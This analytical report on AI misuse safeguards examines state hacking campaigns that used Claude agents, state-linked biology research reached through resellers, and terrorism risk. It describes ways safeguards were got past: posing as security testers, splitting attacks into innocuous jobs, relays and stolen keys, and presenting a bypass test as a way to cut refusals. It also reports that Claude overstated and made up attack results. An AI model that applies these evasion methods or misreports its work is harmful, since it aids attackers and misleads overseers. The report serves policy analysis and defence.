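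The classifiers' breadth also burdened honest biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 7 August Anthropic had reduced biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms. The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. We can infer little from the 85% figure about how much protection Anthropic gave up, because many of the blocked questions were probably harmless. If a model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have called for protection on the most likely routes to a novel weapon, but below it Anthropic could decide for itself how much to block.

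Anthropic relies on trusted access for scientists who need the blocked capabilities. In June it was only beginning to set this up for biology. By November, any organisation doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Even with these measures, Anthropic did not claim that it could keep states out. In June, it wrote that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that states were prioritizing such attempts, or that the risk was greater than for other models already on the market. For models above the threshold, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument that attackers would gain no significant help,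 which would have been hard to reconcile with that admission. Anthropic did not need to make this argument because Mythos 5 fell below the threshold.

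## State espionage groups using commercial AI models

A developer can more easily justify not designing its misuse safeguards to withstand state-backed attackers if government experts gain little from commercial models and would not risk using ordinary accounts, which the developer can inspect. Cybersecurity is the best field for checking both assumptions, because AI companies have caught state hackers on their platforms and published what the hackers were doing.

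Anthropic bans accounts for malicious hacking no matter who is behind them, so these cases show how its general cyber safeguards performed against state-backed attackers. They do not directly test its ASL-3 safeguards, which do not cover hacking.

### The September 2025 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, which lets a model work through long tasks and run other software by itself. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the activity with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, more cautiously describes the link to China as "likely". The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions,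 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes so that another operator could take over. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take.

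Claude's refusal training failed because the operators posed as security testers and never showed the model the whole attack, so each job looked legitimate. Monitoring worked better, but Anthropic says the sustained activity triggered detection only after the group had launched its campaign. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second, which made the attack visible in the overall pattern.

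Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. But it also saw signs that the group had passed its access to the victims' networks on to other teams. Those teams could stay in the networks without using Claude, so banning accounts would not remove them. Anthropic did not say whether the group returned under other names.

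### GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operator

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an actor it calls GTG-20006 targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, intelligence and defence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR).

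The actor used AI at every stage. AI agents researched targets, set up and ran phishing sites, carried out commands inside victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access credentials, ran on a schedule without human involvement. People still chose each target and refined the agents' instructions when needed.

Agents also monitored whether security products detected the actor's malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it, and the actor put it back into use. Detection normally slows attackers down, because they must then spend time building new tools. Anthropic argues that automation reverses this, "at least in theory", since attackers may now replace a tool faster than defenders can learn to detect it.

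The actor copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a software kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking the system apart and learned about a product the manufacturer had not announced. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

Anthropic has not explained how it found GTG-20006. It may have had help, because other companies were tracking the same people. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* describes hackers who redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to infect their devices, a method that Anthropic also saw GTG-20006 use. Microsoft attributed the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard and thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting its investigation, without saying who alerted whom. Companies have shared such leads for years. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors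 in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the company gave OpenAI information from hackers' known infrastructure so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its platform.

Anthropic does not mention any request by GTG-20006 that its safeguards blocked. Given how many tasks the actor completed, the safeguards must have missed a lot. Anthropic had announced better cyber classifiers in November 2025 in response to the Chinese campaign. Microsoft dates the Russian group's AI-assisted operations from February 2026, so the new classifiers evidently did not stop a second intelligence service from using Anthropic's models. Some of those operations may have relied on other companies' models, however.

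The effect of the bans is also unclear. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked accounts linked to the group, while Anthropic says only that it disrupted the activity. Blocking accounts cannot recover email the group had already stolen. The group had also registered its own devices in victims' cloud systems, and those devices would probably keep their access until the victims removed them. Anthropic has not published anything about whether the group slowed down after losing access to Claude.

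### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have seen

Google's findings began modestly. Google (2025) reported in November of that year that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran and China had tried to use AI for jobs ranging from reconnaissance to data theft. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), part of a regular series, described "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had more specific examples:

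- UNC2814, a group linked to China, used Gemini, Google's model, to look for flaws in router software.
- APT27, also linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on an application that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from.
- APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google did not name the model.

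Google thought that APT45's resulting collection of attacks would have been "impractical to manage without AI assistance". If Google is right, AI let the group do something it otherwise couldn't, which is more than a gain in productivity. But Google also found that hackers most commonly use AI as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. In a response similar to Anthropic's, Google says it disabled the accounts behind the activity and strengthened its models and security controls (Google, 2026).

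In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. Anthropic had seen a state group do this fourteen months earlier.

Microsoft's evidence is useful because it comes from investigating attacks, while AI companies mainly see what happens in their users' accounts. Microsoft concluded that AI supported "a significant portion" of the Russian group's operations. It also found unusually thorough and consistent code comments in one of the group's programs, which suggested that an AI might have helped write it.

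Anthropic is not the only source for the claim that state hackers use commercial AI. OpenAI publishes similar reports on misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, found Anthropic's report more useful to defenders because it analyses several campaigns in depth and lists technical traces that security teams can search for. OpenAI's only contribution to the evidence on the Russian group is the help that Microsoft acknowledged.

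### How much the hackers gained

Both espionage groups could already hack, so Claude mainly provided labour. In one example from the 2025 campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Even if Claude took only an hour per job and the operator took the full ten minutes to review each one, one person could supervise six jobs at once.

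The real number was probably lower, because the operators had to check Claude's work. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Sceptics questioned Anthropic's 2025 claims almost immediately (*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*). Anthropic's own evidence supports some of that doubt. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and only a handful of roughly thirty attempts succeeded. The company also corrected its announcement a day after publishing it, because it had wrongly written that Claude made thousands of requests per second.

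The 80–90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not a measure of uplift. A group could hand nine-tenths of its routine work to Claude and breach only the four organisations its staff would have breached anyway. It would then have saved time but caused no additional harm, unless it used that time to attack someone else. Nobody has published an estimate of what either group could have done without AI.

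GTG-20006 is better evidence that AI gives attackers a real advantage. The actor maintained its tools automatically, sorted more data than a few people could easily read, and used AI for one task after another. Microsoft independently observed this reliance on AI. However, Midnight Blizzard was stealing diplomatic email long before these models existed, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. We can be fairly confident that AI made the group faster and let it handle more victims, but we can't be confident that the drone software would have been safe if the group hadn't used AI.

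All the cyber cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, although it did find someone using one of them to try to copy that model's abilities. Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos can do in harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and the hackers may also have found the older models good enough.

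Both sides of the argument can use this finding. If the safeguards kept state hackers away from Fable, that would suggest stricter safeguards can hinder a state. If the hackers didn't need Fable, even a model well below the frontier is useful to an intelligence service. Either way, these cases can't show how Fable's safeguards would hold up if the SVR seriously tried to get past them.

The premise that states gain little from AI models looks wrong for cyberattacks if saved labour counts as a gain. Apart from Google's judgement about APT45, it is unclear whether states have gained abilities they lacked. A developer that doesn't design its safeguards to withstand states, because states already have experts, would need to explain why saving those experts' time doesn't matter. It matters a lot in espionage, because an agency's hackers only have time to attack so many targets. The cyber evidence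 doesn't establish whether states gain much in biology, where laboratory work is also a bottleneck.

### Ordinary accounts and stolen ones

The two campaigns contradict the premise that states would avoid commercial accounts. The Chinese group used an American company's product even though China has capable AI developers.

The safeguards missed much of what these groups did, but they gave Anthropic leads to investigate. Anthropic pieced together GTG-20006's targets, malware and working methods from its activity, and learned the online handle of one operator, "JackPoterz". It then shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not have exposed itself to the developer in this way.

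We know only about the groups that companies caught. A more careful state group might have used Claude for a year without anyone noticing, or avoided it entirely. Martin points out that Anthropic did not publish figures on how much misuse it detects overall, so nobody outside the company can estimate how typical these cases are. Anthropic describes them as some of the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Martin also quotes David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, as saying that the public learned about these operations only because Anthropic investigated them, and that companies will stop publishing such reports if nobody rewards or requires them.

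Banning an account also does less to stop an attacker who can easily get another. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that register accounts automatically and give hackers anonymous access to paid models. Anthropic caught operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba running more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

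Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening their own accounts. An API key is a code that lets software use a customer's account, and thieves can find keys that customers have accidentally left in public files. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used only stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties and media. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the legitimate customers. Identity checks on new accounts do not prevent this, because the account's owner has already passed them. An intelligence service could certainly use the same method.

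Restricting access to the model itself worked better. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. None of these methods worked, but an intelligence service would keep trying for longer.

### Can a cyber safeguard apply only to some attackers?

CyberScoop explains that for decades, investigators took a sophisticated operation as a sign of state backing and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now says that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported a similar warning from Google in the same week. If Anthropic and Google are right, a developer will find it difficult to design cyber safeguards only for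 small groups and leave defense against states to others.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

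The Chinese group from 2025 got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the hacking techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to how the group connected ordinary techniques into an attack that Claude could run by itself. A safeguard based on detecting rare or unusually advanced techniques might therefore have ranked a state campaign alongside dozens of middling ones.

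The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic also selected accounts it had enough detail about, which may have left out attackers who hid their purpose well. The risk score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that a user's skill is a poor guide to how dangerous the account is. It is weaker evidence about who owns the account, because the published analysis sorts accounts by risk instead of by sponsor.

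Anthropic's September report describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including several governments, and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not say that a government directed it. One of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The students might have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or practising their skills.

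The group also used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic's 2025 weapons policy had treated the ability to develop attacks from such flaws as something that distinguished the few state-backed groups it excluded. If undergraduates can now find such flaws with a commercial model, that ability no longer distinguishes those groups.

Anthropic attributed both espionage campaigns to states, but only after investigating them. For GTG-20006, it relied on the choice of targets, an operator's language and the group's methods. A classifier has to decide within seconds whether to allow a request, and it usually has no reliable information about who employs the user, so it can't apply a weaker rule to the SVR than to criminals.

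Developers can base their rules on the activity instead. Guru and colleagues found that the best single marker of a high-risk account was using AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts did so, and they scored nearly ten points above average. Anthropic's most capable models now block some activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Security professionals can apply for permission to use the models for work that both attackers and defenders do. The same rules apply to state hackers and teenagers, but state hackers are more likely to pass the vetting.

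A developer still needs an attacker model for testing, but leaving states out of it saves less effort in cybersecurity than it might seem. The hacktivist with stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and breached at least 14, so even a test limited to lone attackers would have to include automated agents, hijacked accounts and a campaign lasting at least a month.

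## State-linked biology research on Claude in 2026

Scientists linked to state institutions used Claude in 2026 for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of them were contributing to a weapon. Anthropic described five cases in the September report that also covered the Russian espionage campaign. As far as the company knew, no private firm had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

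Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It stressed that the people involved were working scientists, that it was not alleging any intent to harm, and that naming them or their laboratories could put them at risk. It said they had bypassed the controls that stop people in certain countries from using Claude. The blocked countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

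| Subject of the research | Institutional link | Claude model | What the classifier did | Anthropic's estimate of the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Apparently civilian applicants, with the work planned at a military research institute | Undisclosed | Blocked the grant application, though Claude later edited related documents | None |
| Bird flu | A "credible institutional context", with no further details | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Blocks such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones | Limited and mainly "clerical" |
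| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Opus 5 | Let the work through | None, but Claude drafted a whole grant application |
| Venom toxins | A state-supported research program | Undisclosed | Largely let the work through | None |
| Bacterial and other toxins, and a viral protein | A national public research program | Undisclosed | Largely let the work through | None |

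Gounder, a physician, was too generous in writing that Anthropic had blocked "five concerning chats", because Claude gave at least some help in each.

### The operator who regained access within days

In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was going to host the work. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked the request.

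The investigation found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, so the provider didn't store the conversations. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, for their own work. They knew their customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

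Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and alerted authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no data. The operator also created a test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

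The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it, which emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them. Anthropic inferred from the documents that the scientists had moved beyond a funding proposal.

In the novice-based safety case described earlier, every ban delays an attacker. A reseller can reduce that delay because it replaces accounts for all its customers at once. A virologist who has never written a jailbreak or opened a false account can pay someone who does both for a living. This operator recovered in days, and no one has shown that an intelligence service was behind it.

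### Bird flu research on weaker models

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using a rented US server and an email address that concealed their identity. The plan was at a very early stage, but it involved making a virus with greater pandemic potential, and the research group probably had samples to work with.

Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was "primarily clerical" and much less than a more capable model would have given. It says the classifiers that block this kind of work on its stronger models pushed the researcher towards Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. These models have fewer safeguards because they are less capable.

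That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic does not describe any attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model. "Clerical" also seems to understate help that included study ideas and design, even if the ideas were weak. Still, the researcher got limited help and Anthropic could read the messages, which is roughly what a developer would want if it could not keep the researcher out altogether.

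### A grant application in an hour

The orthopoxvirus application came through another reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to draft the entire application in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans.

The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone trying to preserve or strengthen a virus's defences against the immune system.

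Choosing a hypothesis and planning experiments for a grant application is scientific work that can take a team weeks. A state laboratory presumably has staff who can write such an application, and the application does not itself produce a weapon. Anthropic does not estimate how good the application was or how much time Opus 5 saved, so the case shows that a state-linked laboratory found the model useful, but not how much it helped.

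### Toxin work allowed "by design"

The venom researcher built a catalogue of toxins from several kinds of animal and a system for improving them. The researcher was looking for painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the same structures could lead to paralysing agents. In the other toxin case, a researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national program and wrote the program's quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to describe some of the toxins and proteins vaguely in them, so Anthropic may have learned more about the project than the people who received the reports.

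Anthropic says its classifier interfered little with either project and that "this was by design". The classifier was meant to keep novices from getting the information needed to make known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

The developer of such a classifier has to decide which subjects it should block. If the expected attacker is a novice, the developer lists what someone with little training would need to copy an existing weapon. That list does not include a new venom compound, because no one has used it as a weapon, it cannot spread from person to person, and a novice would probably not know what to do with the design. A test of the classifier against novices would therefore have counted these conversations as correctly allowed. A more accurate classifier would also have allowed them, because the developer had not designed it to block this work.

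Anthropic built the classifier with amateurs in mind, but it also blocked the chikungunya request from state-linked virologists because their research overlapped with what a novice might misuse. A safeguard designed for novices protects against experts only when they seek the same help a novice would, so it is least likely to stop experts working on something new.

Anthropic had assigned novel weapons to its separate CB-2 threat model. It says the narrow classifiers made sense for its 2025 models, which were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

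Experts also supported the focus on novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, who said that AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. But these experts also named states, and a government with a modest biology program may need help with problems that a leading program solved long ago. A classifier designed to stop novices would block only some of those questions.

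Fable 5's broader classifier covers toxicology and molecular design, so it would probably have caught much of the toxin work. Anthropic found no biological misuse on Fable or Mythos. But when Fable 5 blocks a biology question, it now passes the question to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 cannot help an attacker as much. If Opus 5 answers an expert's question, the only protection is the difference in ability between the two models.

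### Why a request does not reveal intent

Biologists often have to handle dangerous material to do useful work. To make a live vaccine, they grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom, as Anthropic points out, so the stated purpose of a project like the venom catalogue could easily be the real one.

Anthropic thinks a user who openly asks for a weapon is probably not very sophisticated, because a capable attacker would present the work as medicine or defence. The attacker may not have to lie about this. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who later defected to the United States, described scientists who learned the program's real purpose only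 after joining an inner circle.

If a similar program existed today, its junior scientists could ask Claude questions about what they sincerely believed was vaccine research. Neither a classifier nor an interviewer could detect harmful intent in these scientists, because they would have none. Only the people running the program would know its real purpose, and they might never use Claude themselves.

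A developer can learn more from the context, such as who funds the work, where it takes place and what else the same group is asking. In the chikungunya case, the military institute was one reason Anthropic was suspicious. But if a sincere scientist can still be working for a weapons program, as the Biopreparat comparison suggests, then an innocent researcher at a suspect institute can't give any answer that would remove the suspicion.

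### Experts who dispute the suspicion

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program. He told Gounder that a military link does not make research offensive, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops. Gounder adds that up to $2 billion could move from the US National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon under a new biodefence agreement. A foreign company that treated military funding as a warning sign would have to suspect a lot of American research.

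Before linking a project to a weapons program, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a program. Anthropic may have looked at some of this. Because it withheld the names, outsiders can't check its judgement of the institutions, though it had good reason to protect scientists it wasn't accusing of anything.

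Koblentz also thinks the researchers may have used false identities and relays either to keep a weapons project secret or to get the best tools for their careers. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues already get.

This objection is persuasive about access. A cancer researcher and a weapons scientist in a blocked country would both need a reseller or a false location to use Claude, so using one is little evidence of which they are. Being in a blocked country doesn't explain the vague progress reports, although a legitimate scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results. Koblentz also argues that all the research concerned pathogens that currently threaten public health, which fits chikungunya and bird flu much better than the toxins.

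Anthropic's position is closer to Koblentz's than some of the reactions were. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Klein and Koblentz disagree mainly about how much weight the military link deserves.

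### Thirty-five research efforts in thirty days

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning they could serve peaceful or harmful ends, but Anthropic did not say how many. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* wrongly describes all 35 as potentially concerning.

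The count is a better guide to what scientists at these institutions usually do with Claude than the five cases are, because Anthropic picked the cases to illustrate its concerns. The count supports Koblentz's warning against assuming the worst. But it is probably too low, because Anthropic could count only the work it could see and connect to an institution. The people behind the chikungunya platform, for example, used a service that kept no conversations so that their work would not be seen.

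Claude's help with the dual-use work ranged from organising documents to what Anthropic calls "true research assistance and acceleration". The 2025 argument for leaving states out of the attacker model was that Claude would add little to what they could already do. Anthropic's examples don't show that Claude has helped a weapons program, but they do show that scientists at state institutions now consider it worth a good deal of trouble to use.

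### Trusted access for skilled users

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical fields. A filter could either allow the venom project, which would help a drug developer and a weapons developer equally, or block it for both. The company now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted access, while still using classifiers to guard against the most dangerous content.

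Under trusted access, the developer decides whether to help based on who the user is rather than what they ask. An expert can reword a request in a minute, but inventing a laboratory with a history of publications and a responsible director takes much longer. Vetting also gives the developer someone to contact if the work changes direction. For this, Anthropic wants evidence about accounts and institutions, and to retain enough data to spot misuse.

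Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. When it released the model in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic hoped to admit international partners.

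The trusted access program would have done little to prevent the five cases, since none of them involved Mythos or Fable. The orthopoxvirus customer used Opus 5, which is generally available. To stop similar work, Anthropic would have to put Opus 5's research abilities behind the same vetting. Otherwise, the program would protect only the best model, and unvetted customers could still use the second best.

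Data retention is another weak point. Anthropic has said it needs retained data to detect misuse, but in September it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention. This was a stopgap until it could introduce a system in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Fable 5.1 still blocks research biology, which limits the danger. But a customer that was secretly reselling access, as the chikungunya platform was, could not be trusted to review its own data for misuse.

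### Andrew Weber's argument for denying access

Andrew Weber oversaw US nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs in the Obama administration and is now at the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organisation. He read Anthropic's report before its release and told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence doesn't establish that such developers used the models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they did.

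Weber's recommendation does not depend on that description. He argues that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so it is "imperative that we deny their researchers access" to such capable models. He would restrict tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers. Biopreparat helps explain why he would exclude researchers who may have done nothing wrong. If a country hides its weapons work inside ordinary institutes, and its scientists may not know what they are contributing to, a developer can't safely admit only the innocent ones.

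Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report in advance and shares the concern. She said AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind seemingly legitimate research.

Shutting out the institutions would considerably hinder science. If, say, seven of the 35 research efforts had dual-use potential, shutting them all out would stop four ordinary projects for each one that raised concern, and some of the seven might be harmless too. Bird flu and chikungunya cross borders, so slower research on them in China or Russia could also hurt people elsewhere.

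Fable 5's broad classifiers have already hindered scientists in countries that Anthropic serves. Anthropic accepted this because refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it still described Fable 5 as unusable for professional biology and drug development. Constantin reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, and Sørensen wrote in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that even hobbyists complained. Trusted access can spare established laboratories much of this disruption, but hobbyists have no institution to vouch for them.

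Weber's phrase "their researchers" does not specify whom a developer should exclude. A developer that screened by nationality could turn away a Chinese citizen at a Boston hospital and admit a European hired by a front company. Screening by institution is fairer and more relevant to the danger, but applicants may do the work somewhere other than the institution they list. The chikungunya applicants, for example, appeared to be civilians until Anthropic noticed the military institute.

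Anthropic already refuses to serve the three countries Weber names, but the people in its five cases gained access despite its regional controls. A stricter rule would change little unless the company could enforce it against resellers who return within days.

Those who do lose access can go elsewhere, as the chikungunya platform's fallback to another company's model shows. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't name that model or say whether it answered. If it did, and its answers were about as good, Claude's refusal didn't hinder the scientists. Switching also has a drawback for everyone else, because the original developer can no longer see the work. Anthropic argues that users inadvertently reveal secrets that could help governments respond to a threat, citing the researcher who wanted vague progress reports. But it can gather such information only from people who use its models, and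 those people are getting some help from them.

One developer can't prevent diversion by tightening its own rules, because competitors are free to answer the questions that Claude refuses. Anthropic says other companies have taken similar steps with their most advanced biology capabilities, but these efforts are voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. In a public post that Gounder quotes, he said the "more serious bad news" is that no US policy requires anyone to assess advanced AI models for biological risks.

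## Terrorist groups and state proxies: Aum Shinrikyo and a Yemeni missile cell

A company that designs its safeguards for novices and leaves state programs to governments may be unprepared for a terrorist group whose abilities fall between the two. Such a group can have money, trained scientists and a wish to kill thousands of people, and still lack some of the expertise it needs. Advice from a model may help this kind of group the most, because a novice has no laboratory to try it in and a large state program probably employs someone who already knows the answer.

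Most of the experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, is particularly concerned about individuals with some expertise, according to *Bio hazards* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone attackers remain limited by their skills and by the physical work, but that members of an organised group can pool their skills and equipment to turn information into "operational capacity".

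In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, extends the criticism to ordinary weapons, arguing that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction although terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. The Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and trains some of them in person. In one of Brobst's scenarios, militants who already intend to attack capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate. They lack only the ability to read its manual, which a model translates for them. A classifier built to detect pathogen recipes would not block the translation.

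### Scholars who doubt that advice is the obstacle

Few groups have both the skill and the desire to commit mass murder. US universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biology and medicine, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

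*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article in a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has not yet shown a serious ability to use such weapons. The article finds that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities. It also warns that spending time and money on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for other counterterrorism work.

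Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs at George Mason University, thinks most programs fail for reasons that better instructions would not fix. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that they lack tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, and struggle to combine the work of different specialists. The staff of a Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan had detailed instructions and samples from the institute that designed the weapon, but still needed five years to produce it, and scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them. Secret programs also tend to keep their people apart to avoid detection, which makes learning harder.

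This objection is much stronger when the attacker is a novice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people without basic knowledge can't judge whether a model's advice is correct, but she accepts that a model may help experts diagnose problems. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often a trained but incomplete team fails because it lacks advice. The best-documented example of such a team is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult.

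### Aum Shinrikyo's money, scientists and attacks

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had become a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election but won hardly any votes. Its leaders then decided to bring about the apocalypse Asahara had predicted. Much of what we know about the cult's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed its former leaders.

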